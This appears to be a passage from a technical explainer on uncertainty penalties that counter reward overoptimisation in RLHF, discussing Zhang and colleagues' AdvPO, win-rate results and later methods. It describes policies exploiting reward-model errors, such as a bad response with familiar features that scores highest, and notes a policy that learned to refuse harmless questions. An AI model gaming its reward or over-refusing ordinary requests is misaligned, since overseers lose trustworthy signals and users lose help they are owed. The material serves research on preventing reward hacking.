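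This formula treats each response as if a person had scored it, although the training data contain only comparisons. The loss for a pair depends on the difference between the two feature vectors, so anything the two responses have in common cancels out. Suppose one feature equals 1 in every response of 1,000 training pairs. The comparisons contain no information about its weight. But with λ = 1, the corresponding entry of M is 2,001, so a new response in which that feature equals 3 gets an uncertainty of only 0.07b from that feature, while a matrix built from the differences would give 3b.

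The simplest way to use U is to subtract it from each response's reward. Zhang and colleagues also propose Adversarial Policy Optimization (AdvPO), which uses the worst plausible final-layer weights for the policy's responses as a whole. The resulting penalty is b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), where g is the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of reference responses. This is milder than penalizing each response separately, because opposite deviations cancel in the average. With M = diag(101, 2), two responses whose features differ from the reference average by (0, 1) and (0, −1) would each get a penalty of 0.71b separately but no penalty together.

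Zhang and colleagues tested whether U detects overoptimisation, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and U rose as the gap between the two reward models' scores widened. The disagreement among three smaller reward models followed this gap less closely, especially in text summarisation.

They then trained policies on real human preferences, and GPT-4 and people judged the responses in pairs. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the first method won and lost; the rest were ties.

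| Comparison | Dialogue, won–lost | Summaries, won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| U subtracted from each reward, against PPO | 33.5–27.0 | 50–30 |
| U subtracted from each reward, against ensemble penalty | 39.5–31.0 | 64–26 |
| AdvPO, against PPO | 31.0–20.0 | 75–18 |
| AdvPO, against PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25.0 | 55–39 |

The penalty helped in every comparison, though some margins are small. The dialogue percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 comparisons. With that many, a lead of 6.5 points is only slightly more than one standard error. Much of AdvPO's lead on summaries came from the reference responses, since the lead shrank from 57 points to 16 when PPO used them too. The ensemble had three models with 3 billion parameters each, compared with one model of 7 billion, so both its rewards and its uncertainties may have been less accurate.

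### Why a penalty can fail under optimisation

Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from the estimated reward changes which errors the policy can exploit. Suppose a policy could write 1,000 responses to a prompt. Of these, 989 are ordinary, with an estimated reward of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. The other 11 are bad but have an estimated reward of 5. Ten of them have unusual features and an uncertainty of 5, so the penalty reduces their score to 0. The eleventh has familiar features and an uncertainty of 0.1, so its score is 4.9. The uncertainty separates bad responses from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.95, but the eleventh bad response still scores highest.

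*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about the reward itself, which has to be reliable in the regions that optimisation moves towards as well as accurate on existing labels. The argument also applies to the variance. Feature collapse may be rare among ordinary responses, but a policy that gains from it will produce more of the affected responses.

Zhang and colleagues' first test could not reveal this problem, because the policy was trained only to maximise the reward, not to keep U low. Their AdvPO runs are more informative, because U stayed stable during training and the larger reward model's scores stayed high instead of falling as they did with PPO. The policy therefore does not seem to have found many serious errors with low uncertainty, at least in training runs of that length. A stable U alone would not have shown this, because U would also stay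 stable if the policy were successfully exploiting such errors.

Later work has developed the penalty in several directions. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it from a probability distribution over the reward r. The pessimistic reward is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting point. If r is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β), so the penalty is proportional to the variance, not to the standard deviation as in Zhang and colleagues' formula. With β = 0.1, a variance of 0.5 lowers the reward by 2.5. The size of the variance matters here as well as its ranking, so an error in the scale factor makes the policy too cautious or too bold.

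*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty of nearly the same form as the last-layer variance. Its matrix comes from responses the policy wrote before reinforcement learning, not from the reward model's training pairs. It also measures a response's features from those of a typical response instead of from zero, so a short feature vector alone does not produce a low penalty. But two responses with the same features still get the same penalty.

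Other methods learn the uncertainty separately. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains the reward model to output its own uncertainty. With a penalty based on that uncertainty, the policy kept improving for more than 950 training steps, longer than with the other methods tested, while a policy trained on an ordinary reward model learned to refuse harmless questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward both where the model is uncertain and where human preferences are uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a penalty when a program picks the best of several finished responses. It trains its uncertainty function only on school mathematics problems and tests it on harder mathematics and unrelated reasoning tasks.

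Zhang and colleagues also suggest using the uncertainty to choose which responses people should label next. This would improve the reward model where uncertainty is high, but it would miss bad responses with familiar features. To find those, people would also have to check some of the policy's highest-scoring responses whose uncertainty is low.
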